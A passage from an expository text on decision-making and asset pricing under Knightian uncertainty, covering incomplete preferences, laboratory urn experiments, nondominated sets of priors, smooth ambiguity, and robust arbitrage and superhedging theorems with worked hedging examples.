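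A person whose preferences have both properties averages the results of the two tests. For the bet on horse 1 against the bet on horse 3, the firm-adviser test gives −5 cents, the better of the two advisers' worst cases. The no-opposition test gives +5 cents, the worse of their best cases. The average is zero, so the person is indifferent between the two bets.

In a related model, some priors count for more than others. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, uses preferences that give each prior a tolerance, which is larger for less plausible priors. *X* is at least as good as *Y* if, under each prior, its expected utility falls short of *Y*'s by no more than that prior's tolerance. This ranking can be intransitive. If a prior's tolerance is 5 units, *X* may fall 3 units short of *Y*, and *Y* 3 units short of *Z*, but *X*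 then falls 6 units short of *Z*, which exceeds the tolerance. Nakamura notes that these preferences are transitive only when they are Bewley preferences, where every tolerance is either zero or infinite.

### A laboratory test with two urns

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, tested for incomplete preferences with students in Maastricht. Each participant made 21 choices between a draw from urn A and a draw from urn B, and a ball of the winning colour paid €15. Urn A's winning probability was known and fell from 100% to 0% in steps of five percentage points. Urn B always held 100 balls, some red and some black, in an unknown proportion. Participants could also say they were indifferent, and a fair random device then picked the urn.

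Someone with a single prior should be indifferent in at most one choice. So should someone who follows maxmin, because they compare urn A only with urn B's lowest winning probability. But if someone's priors put urn B's winning probability anywhere from 33% to 47%, the unanimity order doesn't rank the urns when urn A wins with probability 35%, 40% or 45%. Such a person may well let the random device decide in all three cases.

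Of the 55 participants, Cettolin and Riedl analysed the 35 who made no obviously inferior choice at either end of the list. Among these, 48% chose the indifference option at least twice, 29% chose it once and 23% never did. In another group, a sure payment of €7.50 replaced urn B, and 90% chose the indifference option at most once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the repeated choices. A third group could win €20 from urn B. A higher prize should make people undecided at higher winning probabilities for urn A, and significantly more participants in this group chose the indifference option at probabilities of 55% and 60%.

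Some participants may randomise because they like to, rather than because they cannot decide. To separate these explanations, Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment that measured how much participants would pay to randomise. Those who like randomising should be willing to pay for it, but those who cannot decide need not be. Among the participants whose choices did not fit the standard complete models, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The rest behaved in ways consistent with both.

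Other experiments also find incomplete preferences but suggest different causes. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, asked 218 students to bet on which of two shapes was larger. The choices were consistent with a single prior in 53% of rounds, but in about a sixth of rounds they did not fit even a very broad class of complete preferences. The students only had to judge which shape was larger, so this points to uncertain beliefs. Nielsen and Rigotti let people skip comparisons between gambles, and 39% did so at least once, though only in about 3% of comparisons. The share was the same when the probabilities were known, which suggests uncertain tastes rather than several priors.

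These results concern unanimity of expected values or utilities, not the quasi-sure order. If the priors for urn B allow both a win and a loss, the quasi-sure order does not rank the two urns in any of the 19 choices where urn A's winning probability is strictly between 0% and 100%. In the first experiment, participants chose the indifference option only 2.1 times on average.

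## Why no single valuation registers every gain

Rules such as maxmin make a ranking complete by giving each contract a number. Expected value under a single prior does this too, and it also registers every gain that has a positive probability. It is linear, so the value of a sum is the sum of the values, and doubling a payoff doubles its value. A linear valuation is strictly positive if it gives a value above zero to every payoff that is nonnegative and not negligible.

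With several priors, a gain can have an expected value of zero under one and a positive expected value under another. A $1 bet on a rate cut is worth nothing under the inflation prior but 50 cents under the recession prior. Under the average of the two priors, the bet is worth 25 cents, and every other gain also has a positive value because only polar events are null. Every dominated set of priors has a mixture like this, so it has a strictly positive valuation. Liebrich and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, so for bounded payoffs, a strictly positive linear valuation exists for the quasi-sure order if and only if the set of priors is dominated.

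### Why the values run out

Suppose again that a share's volatility is constant and may be any number from 10% to 30%. For each *v* from 0.01 to 0.09, a bet on *v* pays $1 if the realised variance is exactly *v* and nothing otherwise. Each bet is certain to win under some prior, so none is negligible.

Now suppose that a valuation is linear and strictly positive, and choose the unit so that a certain $1 has a value of 1. Take any *n* different variances. At most one of the *n* bets pays, so a trader who receives $1 for certain and owes the payments on all *n* bets never ends up below zero. The trader keeps the dollar if the variance is any other number. This position is therefore nonnegative and not negligible, and its value must be positive:

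1 − (value of bet 1 + … + value of bet *n*) > 0.

So fewer than *m* of the bets can be worth 1/*m* or more. As with probability measures, it follows that only countably many bets have a positive value. But the range contains uncountably many variances, so some bets have no positive value, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof adds only finitely many values at a time, so it also rules out expected values under probabilities that are finitely but not countably additive.

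The same argument covers every nondominated set, provided that such a set always has uncountably many disjoint non-polar events. Liebrich and colleagues derive this from a theorem in mathematical statistics, but the proof of the Halmos–Savage theorem can also be adapted by replacing the dominating measure with the assumption that every collection of disjoint non-polar events is countable.

- *Supports.* For a prior *P*, collect disjoint non-polar events that are null under *P* until no more fit. The collection is countable, so its union is also null under *P*. The rest of the state space is the support of *P*, and every null event of *P* inside it is polar.
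- *A countable list.* Collect disjoint non-polar events, each inside the support of some prior, until no more fit. This collection is countable too, so it needs only a countable list of priors.
- *The mixture.* Suppose an event *A* is null under every prior on the list. Its part inside each collected event is then polar. If the rest of *A* were not polar, some prior would give it positive probability, and the part of it inside that prior's support would still fit in the collection. So *A* is polar, and a mixture of the listed priors dominates the whole set.

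A set of probability measures with no dominating measure must have an uncountable collection of disjoint non-polar events, and no linear valuation can assign a positive value to all the bets on these events.

### Utilities that are not linear

A utility can be nonlinear, in which case the values of separate bets may not add up. For example, someone could value each contract at its highest expected value across the priors. Every bet on a single variance is then worth $1, so this valuation registers every gain from a starting point of zero. But a bet that pays on either of two variances is also worth $1, so the valuation does not register the gain from adding the second variance.

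To register gains from every starting point, a utility must be strictly monotone, meaning that it gives *Y* a higher number than *X* whenever *Y* ranks strictly above *X*. Burzoni and colleagues point out that such utilities do not exist in general under Knightian uncertainty.

In the volatility model, the proof uses two contracts for each possible variance *v*. One pays $1 if the realised variance is below *v*, and the other pays $1 if it is *v* or less. They differ only if the variance is exactly *v*, which one prior makes certain, so the second contract ranks strictly higher. A strictly monotone utility must therefore assign it a larger number, which leaves a gap between the two values. If *w* is larger than *v*, both contracts for *w* rank above both contracts for *v*, so the gap for *w* lies entirely above the gap for *v*. Each gap therefore contains a different rational number. But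 there are uncountably many gaps and only countably many rational numbers, so no such utility exists.

This proof assumes nothing about continuity or about attitudes to risk and uncertainty. It does use the fact that variances lie on a line, so that "*v* or less" is an event for every *v*. A general nondominated set of measures may have only an uncountable collection of disjoint non-polar events, and a union of uncountably many of them need not be an event.

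### A chain longer than the whole numbers

Countable unions of events are always events, and they are enough to build a chain of contracts to which no utility can assign strictly increasing values. Contract 0 pays nothing. Contract 1 pays $1 if a first event from the collection occurs, contract 2 pays $1 if the first or a second occurs, and so on. Contract ω comes after all the whole-numbered contracts and pays $1 if any of the events chosen so far occurs. Only countably many events have been chosen and the collection is uncountable, so some event remains. Contract ω + 1 adds it, contract ω + 2 adds another, and the process continues.

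The labels are the countable ordinals, which are positions in a queue that continues past the whole numbers, each with only countably many positions ahead of it. There are uncountably many of these positions. If there were only countably many, the position just behind all of them would also have countably many ahead of it, so it would already be one of them, which is impossible.

Each contract in the chain uses only countably many events, so there is always an unused event for the next contract. In the volatility model, the contracts are bets on larger and larger countable sets of variances. When only the empty event is polar, the contracts can be bets on countable sets of states.

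Each contract ranks strictly below the next, because the next one also pays on an event that is not polar. A strictly monotone utility would rise at every step, leaving a gap between consecutive values. These gaps would not overlap, so each would contain a different rational number. But there are more steps than rational numbers, so no such utility exists.

No strictly monotone utility exists for any nondominated set of measures. If the set is dominated, expected value under a suitable mixture of its measures is strictly monotone on bounded payoffs. A strictly monotone utility therefore exists exactly when a strictly positive linear valuation does, so allowing nonlinear utilities adds no new cases.

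The obstacle is that a valuation must assign real numbers, not that it must rank every pair of payoffs. Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order can be extended to a complete order that keeps all its strict rankings. A person could have complete preferences that respect every strict quasi-sure ranking, but no real-valued utility could represent them. The proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no formula for such preferences.

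### Averaging the priors

One natural repair is to weigh the priors against each other. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, describe a person with a second-order prior μ, which is a probability measure over the priors themselves. The person works out a payoff's expected utility under each prior, applies an increasing function φ to the result, and averages over the priors:

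*V*(*X*) = ∫ φ(*E*(*u*(*X*); *P*)) *d*μ(*P*).

The utility function *u* describes the person's attitude to risk, and φ describes their attitude to not knowing which prior is right. If φ is concave, the person dislikes payoffs whose expected utility varies from prior to prior. For example, if all 61 compositions of Ellsberg's urn are equally likely, utility equals money and φ is the square root, the person values the bet on red the same as a payoff with a known expected value of $30, and the bet on black the same as one with about $26.41. The corresponding values are $60 for "black or yellow" and about $58.65 for "red or yellow". The person therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices despite having a definite second-order prior.

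If φ is linear, Klibanoff and colleagues show that the person maximises expected utility under a single averaged prior, which gives each event *A* the probability

*P̂*(*A*) = ∫ *P*(*A*) *d*μ(*P*).

*Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) notes that second-order priors with the same average then lead to the same behaviour. Someone who is sure that the urn holds 30 black balls makes the same choices as someone who thinks 0 and 60 are equally likely.

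*A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (2026) points out that averaging results across priors generally differs from computing one result under the averaged prior. Suppose the share has no average growth and its volatility is uniformly distributed from 10% to 30%. The standard deviation of the year's change in the log price then averages 20% across the priors, but is about 20.8% under the averaged prior.

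The averaged prior nevertheless determines which gains count, whatever the shape of φ. An event has probability zero under *P̂* exactly when the priors that give it positive probability have a total weight of zero. A gain on such an event changes expected utility only under those priors, so it leaves *V* unchanged. Burzoni and colleagues define a common order in which *X* is at most *Y* if the priors under which *X* ≤ *Y* almost surely have a total weight of one. This is the almost-sure order of *P̂*, so a model with many priors orders payoffs as a model of pure risk would.

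With uniform weights on volatilities from 10% to 30%, a bet on a realised variance of exactly 0.04 is worthless. The bet is certain to pay under the 20% prior, but that prior has zero weight. If φ is linear and utility equals money, a bet that volatility lies between 19.9% and 20.1% is worth one cent, and bets on narrower ranges are worth less. Giving the 20% prior a weight of 1/2 would raise the value of the bet on 0.04 to 50 cents. But only countably many priors can have positive weight, so bets on most other variances would remain worthless.

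Klibanoff and colleagues count the 20% prior as relevant here. For them, the relevant priors are those in the support of μ, the smallest closed set with weight one. Every interval around 20% has positive weight, so the 20% prior belongs to the support. But a gain that occurs only under this prior adds nothing to *V*.

Averaging works better when the probability of every event varies continuously with an unknown parameter. *Risk measures under model uncertainty* proves that the averaged prior then dominates all the priors except those at a set of parameter values with weight zero. There are no exceptions if every interval of values has positive weight, because an event with probability zero under the averaged prior then has probability zero somewhere in every interval and so, by continuity, everywhere. When a share's volatility is known, probabilities vary continuously with its unknown growth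 rate. They do not vary continuously with an unknown volatility, because the probability that the realised variance is exactly 0.04 jumps from 0 to 1 at a volatility of 20%.

Liebrich and colleagues compare this kind of average to the view of a decision maker who consults many experts. For an expert who is certain of one volatility, the relevant scenarios are the price paths with the matching realised variance, and any part of that set that the expert considers impossible is polar. The averaged prior has no such set, because every event to which it assigns probability one contains non-polar events, each tied to a single variance, to which it assigns probability zero.

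### Judging by the worst case

The maxmin rule needs no weights, but it can fail to register gains that occur in almost every state. In an example from Burzoni and colleagues, the state is a number from 0 to 1, no state is ruled out, and a person already owns an amount equal to that number. They are offered a free contract that pays 1 in every state except 0. Their worst state is 0, where they have nothing with or without the contract, so their lowest utility is unchanged and they are indifferent to the offer.

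The same can happen with volatility. In the table, each contract ranks strictly above the previous one in the quasi-sure order. The average uses uniform weights, and utility equals money in all three valuations.

| Contract | Average expected value | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 if the variance is exactly 0.04 | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| $1 unless the variance is exactly 0.01 | $1 | $0 | $1 |
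| $1 for certain | $1 | $1 | $1 |

Each valuation rises at only one of the three steps, and each rises at a different one. Their sum is a utility that rises at every step in the table. But this utility does not rise with every gain, since it gives the same number to a bet on 0.04 and to a bet that pays on either 0.04 or 0.05.

### When the missing gains may not matter

It may be reasonable to ignore such gains. With a single prior, nobody objects to assigning zero value to a contract that pays only if a pointer stops at one exact point. In addition, nobody could use closing prices to settle a bet that realised variance is exactly 0.04, because they give only an estimate of the variance.

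Burzoni and colleagues let the modeller choose which gains are relevant. Traders may not regard a complex contract as a free gain if turning it into cash is expensive, so in some applications only cash might count. Some definitions in the literature they review require a payment in just one state, while others require one in every state, or even a fixed positive amount in every state. An intermediate definition counts only continuous payoffs.

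A single valuation can be sufficient if all payoffs are continuous. Suppose every contract pays a continuous function of the realised variance. A nonnegative contract that pays something at 0.04 then also pays something at all variances close to 0.04. Uniform weights give positive weight to the corresponding range of volatilities, so the contract's average value is positive.

Some exact values matter, however. If a central bank may peg a currency to the dollar, an exchange-rate volatility of exactly zero is a serious possibility, but a uniform distribution from 0% to 30% gives it zero weight. Anyone who averages over volatilities has to identify such values in advance and give each one its own positive weight.

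Averaging also assumes that people have definite probabilities for the priors. Klibanoff and colleagues assume that a person ranks bets on which prior is right by subjective expected utility. If the weights are uniform over volatilities from 10% to 30%, the person must consider a volatility below 20% as likely as one above it, although the original set of priors contains no such judgement.

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, argues that these foundations are problematic. Denti and Pomatto, in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, explain that aversion to unknown probabilities should, if anything, be stronger for bets on which prior is right than for ordinary bets. They add a concern about infinite regress, because someone who needs probabilities for the priors might equally need probabilities for the second-order priors.

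Denti and Pomatto derive the second-order prior from choices among ordinary acts, so they need no assumptions about bets on priors. They assume that the state determines which prior is right, as realised variance does when volatility is constant. They also assume that no single prior has positive weight. In the volatility model, every bet on a single variance is then worthless, and a ranking counts as robust even if it fails under a set of priors with weight zero.

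## Arbitrage and prices when traders share an order and no prior

With a nondominated set of priors, every linear valuation assigns zero value to some gains, but these gains can differ between traders. Burzoni and colleagues use this difference to explain asset prices without a common prior. Their traders share only an order of payoffs, such as the quasi-sure order, and each gain must have positive value for at least one trader.

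The model extends a 1979 theory by Michael Harrison and David Kreps, in which all traders share one prior. They showed that given asset prices can be the equilibrium prices of some economy exactly when the prices leave no arbitrage. An arbitrage is roughly a chance of profit with no money down and no risk of loss.

### Net trades, arbitrage and viability

A net trade is a payoff that a trader can obtain without any initial money. If a share costs $100 and the interest rate is zero, borrowing $100 to buy the share gives the net trade *S* − 100, where *S* is the share's later price. Borrowing a share and selling it gives the opposite net trade, 100 − *S*. Traders can add net trades and multiply them by positive numbers. The model covers markets that ban short selling, because it does not require the opposite of every net trade to be available.

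A payoff is negligible if the common order ranks it equal to zero, and positive if the order ranks it strictly above zero. The modeller chooses which positive payoffs count as real gains, and these are called relevant. In the results below, every positive payoff is relevant unless stated otherwise. A net trade is an arbitrage if it ranks at least as high as some relevant payoff.

Suppose that for every positive whole number *n*, some net trade pays $1 if an event *A* occurs and loses 1/*n* dollars otherwise. None of these trades is an arbitrage if the loss has positive probability, but the loss shrinks to zero as *n* grows while the gain stays at $1. Economists call such a sequence a free lunch with vanishing risk. For the quasi-sure order and finitely many trading dates, Burzoni and colleagues prove that a market without arbitrage also has no free lunch with vanishing risk.

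Besides respecting the common order, each trader's complete ranking favours diversification and satisfies a weak continuity condition. A market is viable if some group of traders meets two conditions:

- *Nobody wants to trade.* For each trader, no net trade is better than doing nothing.
- *Somebody wants each gain.* For every relevant payoff, at least one trader strictly prefers it to nothing.

The first condition also covers people who already own assets and have made their best trades, because they rank "no change" at least as high as any further change. The second condition rules out economies where an arbitrage survives only because no trader values it, as when the only trader is a maxmin agent who is indifferent to a free contract that pays in every state but one.

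### Why viability needs many different traders

Burzoni and colleagues' first theorem is that a market is viable if and only if it has no free lunch with vanishing risk. To see why a viable market has no arbitrage, suppose a net trade ranks at least as high as a relevant payoff. Some trader strictly prefers that payoff to nothing. Because this trader's preference respects the common order, they also strictly prefer the net trade to nothing, which contradicts the first condition.

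To prove the converse, they construct an economy from hedging costs. The hedging cost of a bounded payoff *X* is the least amount of money that, together with some net trade, covers *X*:

*D*(*X*) = inf { *c* : *c* + *ℓ* ≥ *X* in the common order for some net trade *ℓ* }.

A pricing functional *φ* is a linear valuation that respects the common order, values a certain $1 at 1 and gives no net trade a value above zero. If *c* + *ℓ* covers *X*, then

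*φ*(*X*) ≤ *c* + *φ*(*ℓ*) ≤ *c*,

so no pricing functional values *X* above its hedging cost. In a market without free lunches, a separation argument shows that the bound is exact:

*D*(*X*) = sup { *φ*(*X*) : *φ* is a pricing functional }.

A relevant payoff must have a hedging cost above zero, because otherwise traders could get it, or come arbitrarily close to getting it, for nothing. At least one pricing functional therefore gives it a positive value. If there is one trader for each pricing functional, who ranks payoffs by their value under it, then none of these traders wants to trade, and each relevant payoff has a trader who wants it.

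A sublinear expectation values each payoff at its largest expected value over a set of measures. By the second theorem, a market is viable if and only if one can price payoffs with a sublinear expectation that has a mild continuity property, gives every relevant payoff a positive value, and gives no net trade a positive value. The hedging cost *D* is the largest such expectation.

One trader can sometimes replace the group. If a share costs $100 and will be worth either $120 or $90, the only pricing functional is expected value with a probability of 1/3 for $120. A trader who ranks payoffs by this expected value is indifferent to trading the share and wants every gain. With the almost-sure order of a single prior, there may be many pricing measures, meaning probability measures whose expected values are pricing functionals. The Halmos–Savage theorem gives a countable list of them such that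 every gain has a positive expected value under at least one. Mixing the whole list gives a single pricing measure under which every gain has a positive expected value. With a nondominated set of priors and the quasi-sure order, no strictly positive functional exists, so no mixture can replace the group.

Beißner (2012) had already pointed out in *Coherent Price Systems and Uncertainty-Neutral Valuation* that one pricing measure cannot rule out arbitrage when the priors are mutually singular. For example, a pricing measure with the same null events as the 20% volatility prior assigns zero value to a bet that pays if realised variance is 0.0625. A price of zero is consistent with that measure, but it would give traders an arbitrage, because the bet is certain to pay under the 25% prior. When two priors lead to different prices for the same payoff, Beißner argues for using the higher price,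 because a trader cannot choose which prior is true, and this makes the valuation sublinear.

### What each order implies for prices

An order that ranks more pairs of payoffs restricts prices more. The table summarises the results of Burzoni and colleagues for markets where traders can also make the opposite of every net trade. Each result is an equivalence except the one for the unanimity order, which gives only a necessary condition for the market to be viable.

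| Common order | Pricing measures in a viable market |
|---|---|
| Expectation order | The prior is the only pricing measure |
| Almost-sure order | At least one has the same null events as the prior |
| Unanimity order | All of them belong to the set of priors |
| Quasi-sure order | A set of finitely additive ones has the same polar events as the priors |
| Pointwise order | For every state, at least one gives it positive probability |

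The first two results correspond to versions of the efficient market hypothesis, which the economist Eugene Fama set out in 1970. Under the expectation order, every asset has the same expected return as a safe investment. Under the almost-sure order, expected returns are equal only after adjusting the probabilities, so a risky share can earn more than a safe bond on average. A common order based on a second-order prior gives the same result as the almost-sure order, with the averaged prior in place of the single one.

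The pricing measure for the almost-sure order must have exactly the same null events as the prior. Burzoni and colleagues' proposition requires only a bounded density with respect to the prior, although their proof constructs a measure with the same null events. A bounded density is not enough. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth $100 or $110, each with probability 1/2. A measure that makes $100 certain has a bounded density and prices the share correctly, but buying the share with borrowed money is an arbitrage.

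The four-horse race shows how much the order matters. Horse 1 wins with an uncertain probability *p*, and horse 2 wins with probability 1/2 − *p*. If traders can swap a $1 bet on either of these horses for a $1 bet on the other at no cost, a pricing measure must give the two horses the same chance of winning.

| Common order | Pricing measures | Hedging cost of a $1 bet on horse 1 |
|---|---|---|
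| Expectation order, *p* = 0.3 | None | Not defined, because the market has an arbitrage |
| Unanimity order | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 25 cents |
| Quasi-sure order | Every (*q*, *q*, *r*, *s*) with 2*q* + *r* + *s* = 1 | 50 cents |

If everyone is certain that *p* is 0.3 and ranks payoffs by expected value, swapping a bet on horse 2 for one on horse 1 gains 10 cents on average. The swap counts as an arbitrage because it ranks above zero in the expectation order, even though it loses money if horse 2 wins.

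Under the quasi-sure order, a seller of the bet on horse 1 can hedge it with 50 cents and half a swap, which gains 50 cents if horse 1 wins and loses 50 cents if horse 2 wins. Together they pay $1 if horse 1 wins, nothing if horse 2 wins and 50 cents otherwise. Under the unanimity order, 25 cents and half a swap are enough because they have the same expected value as the bet under every prior, but the seller is 25 cents short if horse 1 or horse 2 wins. The lower cost depends on traders accepting losses in some states if gains in others offset them in expectation.

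### A market where one state can change the price

Burzoni and colleagues also study a market with infinitely many states. The state *w* is a number from 0 to 1, the interest rate is zero, and a share costs $1 and pays 2*w* dollars. A bet pays $1 in state 0.75 and nothing in any other state.

Under a uniform prior, the share has an expected payoff of $1, so the prior is a pricing measure. The bet almost surely pays nothing, so its hedging cost in the prior's almost-sure order is zero.

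In the pointwise order, the hedging cost is 2/3 of a dollar. A seller who receives this amount can buy two thirds of a share, which is worth

(2/3) × 2*w* = 4*w*/3

dollars in state *w*. This is never negative, and it is exactly $1 in state 0.75. To see that no smaller amount is enough, consider the measure that gives state 0 probability 1/3 and state 0.75 probability 2/3. The share's expected payoff is (2/3) × $1.50 = $1, so this is a pricing measure, and the expected payoff of the bet is 2/3 of a dollar.

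A similar measure works for every other state. To show that every gain has a positive value under at least one pricing measure, Burzoni and colleagues give probability 1/2 each to *w* and 1 − *w*. The share then pays $1 on average, and a $1 bet on *w* is worth at least 50 cents. This measure prices the share correctly only if the interest rate is zero; a positive rate requires different probabilities.

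Hedging costs are sublinear in this market. By symmetry, a $1 bet on state 0.25 also costs 2/3 of a dollar to hedge. Hedging both bets together costs $1, compared with about $1.33 for hedging them separately, because at most one of them pays.

The quasi-sure order can give the higher cost even with only two priors. Suppose someone starts with the uniform prior and adds a second that gives state 0.75 a probability of one in a million and spreads the rest uniformly over the other states. State 0.75 is no longer polar, so the hedge must pay $1 there. It must also avoid losses in states close to 0, which together have positive probability. The hedging cost therefore rises from zero to 2/3 of a dollar.

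This case also shows why finitely additive measures appear in the general theorem. State 0 is polar, so a pricing measure cannot give it probability 1/3. A countably additive measure can put that probability on states just above 0 instead, which gives the bet a value close to 2/3 of a dollar but never equal to it. A finitely additive measure can give exactly 2/3 by assigning probability 1/3 to every interval just above 0, however short, and no probability to state 0.

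### Trading over several periods

*Arbitrage and Duality in Nondominated Discrete-Time Models* (Bouchard and Nutz, 2015) studies markets with finitely many stocks and trading dates. A strategy specifies how many shares of each stock to hold in each period, depending on what has happened so far. Traders may also buy or sell a finite number of options, but only at the start. With an interest rate of zero, the gain from trading shares is the number held times the price change, summed over all stocks and periods.

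Quasi-sure no-arbitrage means that a strategy that starts with no money and quasi-surely loses none must quasi-surely end with zero. This can hold even if every prior on its own allows arbitrage. Suppose a share costs $100, and one prior makes a rise to $110 certain while another makes a fall to $90 certain. Buying the share is an arbitrage under the first prior and selling it short is an arbitrage under the second, but each strategy loses money under the other prior.

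Bouchard and Nutz prove that the no-arbitrage condition holds if and only if every prior is dominated by some pricing measure that is itself dominated by a prior. The pricing measures and the priors then have the same polar events. In the example, the measure that assigns probability 1/2 to each of $90 and $110 dominates both priors. It also belongs to the set of priors, because the theorem assumes that the set includes mixtures of the possible priors for each period.

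These pricing measures are countably additive, unlike those in the general theorem of Burzoni and colleagues, because of the extra structure of finitely many dates and measurable sets of priors. Their theorem covers far more kinds of market, and they note that countably additive measures are not sufficient in all of them.

If there is no arbitrage, the hedging cost of a payoff *X* is again its largest expected value:

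*D*(*X*) = sup { *E*(*X*; *Q*) : *Q* is a pricing measure that some prior dominates }.

Bouchard and Nutz call this result the superhedging theorem. If the cost is finite, some strategy covers the payoff quasi-surely at exactly this cost, although there may be no pricing measure that attains the supremum.

The theorem also shows that a new contract *X* creates no arbitrage if its price is strictly between its smallest and largest expected values under the pricing measures, when these differ. For the bet on state 0.75 in the pointwise order, the price must be strictly between zero and 2/3 of a dollar. At 2/3, the seller could buy two thirds of a share, break even in states 0 and 0.75, and profit in all others. If the smallest and largest expected values are equal, traders can replicate the contract, and only one price leaves no arbitrage.

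A market is complete if traders can replicate every payoff. Bouchard and Nutz show that a market is complete exactly when there is only one pricing measure, which must then be concentrated on finitely many states. That measure dominates every prior, so a market with a nondominated set of priors is never complete in this setting.

### Reducing the final date to single steps

Standard proofs of such theorems use convergence results that fail for nondominated sets. Computing a hedge under each prior separately would not be enough either, because one would still have to aggregate the hedges into a single strategy that agrees with all of them. Bouchard and Nutz instead solve the problem for one period and then join the periods.

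They begin with a set of possible priors for the next period after each price history. Choosing one of these local priors after every history gives a prior for the whole market. With two days, for example, the probability of an event *A* is

*P*(*A*) = ∫ *P*₁(*A*ₕ; *h*) *dP*₀(*h*),

where *P*₀ is the prior for day one, *P*₁( · ; *h*) is the local prior after the history *h*, and *A*ₕ contains the outcomes of day two that complete *A*. The set includes every measurable way of making these choices. A model in which volatility is unknown but constant therefore needs local priors that depend on the volatility observed so far.

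Any arbitrage over several days contains an arbitrage over a single day. Burzoni and colleagues prove this by finding the first day on which the accumulated gain is positive, meaning quasi-surely nonnegative and not negligible. They then consider two cases for the gain up to the day before.

- *It is negligible.* The trade on the chosen day is then an arbitrage on its own.
- *It is below zero after some histories that do not form a polar event.* A trader can wait and make the chosen day's trade only after those histories. If the original strategy was $5 down, the trade must gain at least $5 to bring it back to zero. This is an arbitrage for someone who starts with nothing.

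Bouchard and Nutz prove that there is no arbitrage over the whole period exactly when, for each date, the histories after which an arbitrage is possible the next day form a polar event.

Suppose the next day allows an arbitrage after every history in some event that is not polar. For each of these histories, the proof needs a holding that quasi-surely loses nothing and a local prior under which that holding gains with positive probability. The holdings should form a strategy, and the local priors should combine into a prior for the whole market. The choices must therefore depend measurably on the history, so that the final gain is a payoff and the integral above is defined. A measurable selection theorem guarantees that such choices exist.

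Reading a final-date inequality one day at a time raises the same issue. If a strategy's final gain is quasi-surely nonnegative, then after almost every history it should be nonnegative quasi-surely under the local priors for the last day. With one prior, this follows from Fubini's theorem, which lets us compute an integral one variable at a time. With many priors, the local prior under which the inequality fails may differ from one history to the next. Combining these local priors into a single prior under which the final inequality fails requires choosing them measurably.

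### A two-day hedge

Hedging costs are found by working backwards from the final date. Suppose a share costs $100 and can move by any amount up to $10 in either direction each day, with no further restriction on the priors. A contract pays one cent times the square of the total price change in dollars. If the changes on the two days are *a* and *b*, it pays

(*a* + *b*)² = *a*² + 2*ab* + *b*² cents.

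At the end of day one, *a* is known. A trader who then holds 0.02*a* shares on day two, selling short if *a* is negative, gains exactly 2*ab* cents. That leaves *a*² + *b*² cents to cover. Each square is at most 100, so an initial $2 always covers the contract.

No smaller amount is enough. If the share moves up or down by exactly $10 each day, independently and with equal probability, its expected change is zero, so this is a pricing measure, and the contract's expected payoff under it is $2. A trader who was certain that the share would move up or down by exactly $6 each day could hedge the same contract for 72 cents.

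In this example, the cost at the end of day one is a simple function of *a*. In general, the largest expected value over infinitely many measures can be a more complicated function of the history, even if the payoff and the prices are simple functions. Bouchard and Nutz therefore use a class of functions that is closed under taking this largest expected value.

### Measurable selection and projective determinacy

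The usual starting point is the Borel sets, which can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. Many arguments about "some prior" or "some holding" involve projections. For example, the set of histories after which some holding makes a profit is the projection of a set of history-holding pairs. As *Projective functions* recounts, Mikhail Suslin realised in 1917 that the projection of a Borel set may not be Borel. Projections of Borel sets are called analytic sets.

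Analytic sets have a probability under every measure and allow measurable selection, so Bouchard and Nutz assume that prices are Borel functions and that the pairs of histories and local priors form an analytic set. But the complement of an analytic set may not be analytic, and combining two functions from the class they use may give a function outside it. Their strategies come from a wider class than the prices, since they need to be measurable only after the null events of any given measure are added. The argument would fail if prices could also come from this wider class, because some sets have a probability under every measure while their projections do not.

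*Robust No-Arbitrage under Projective Determinacy* (Boistard, Carassus and Issaoui, 2025) avoids these restrictions by using projective sets, which are built from Borel sets by finitely many projections and complements. It requires prices, priors and strategies to be projective. Complements of projective sets are projective, and so are compositions of projective functions. However, a countable union of projective sets may not be projective, so some proofs still require tracking how many steps it takes to build each set.

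The standard axioms of mathematics do not settle whether all projective sets have a well-defined length, area or probability, or guarantee that a projective selection is always possible. Boistard and colleagues therefore add the axiom of projective determinacy. It concerns a game in which two players take turns naming whole numbers forever, and the first player wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a given set. The axiom states that if the set is projective, one of the players has a winning strategy.

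The axiom implies that projective sets have a probability under every measure and that measurable selection works for them. Boistard and colleagues use it to prove that there is no arbitrage over the whole period exactly when the one-day markets have none outside a polar event.

They also prove that there is no quasi-sure arbitrage if and only if some smaller set of priors has the same polar events and each prior in it allows no arbitrage. In the earlier example, the prior that makes $90 certain and the prior that makes $110 certain both allow arbitrage, but every mixture that gives both prices positive probability rules it out. Traders who accept the quasi-sure condition can therefore replace their set with one in which each prior is a reasonable market model on its own, without changing the quasi-sure order.

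The standard axioms, if they are consistent, cannot prove projective determinacy. This axiom follows from the existence of certain very large infinite sets, called Woodin cardinals, and mathematicians know of no contradiction that follows from it. Bouchard and Nutz's theorems hold without it for any model that meets their assumptions. The axiom is more useful for problems such as utility maximisation, where repeated optimisation can produce functions outside the class that Bouchard and Nutz use.

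### Pricing without priors

The pointwise order requires no priors, so nobody can choose the wrong ones. It also makes a hedge easy to check, because the hedge has to cover the payoff in every state. Its main disadvantage is that hedges can be expensive. Bouchard and Nutz give the extreme case of a share whose price never changes. Trading it is useless, so if all states are possible, the cost of hedging any contract is the most that the contract can pay.

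A call option shows how much a trader can save by having information about prices. Suppose a share costs $100 today, and the option pays the amount by which tomorrow's price exceeds $100, or nothing if it doesn't.

| Possible prices tomorrow | Hedging cost | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Any price from zero upwards | $100 | One share |
| $80 to $90 or $110 to $120 | $10 | Half a share, with a loan of $40 |
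| $90 or $110 | $5 | Half a share, with a loan of $45 |

If the price has no upper limit, the seller needs a full share to cover very large increases. The price may also fall to zero, so the seller cannot safely borrow any of the $100. The hedge therefore costs as much as the share, and a buyer would be better off buying the share.

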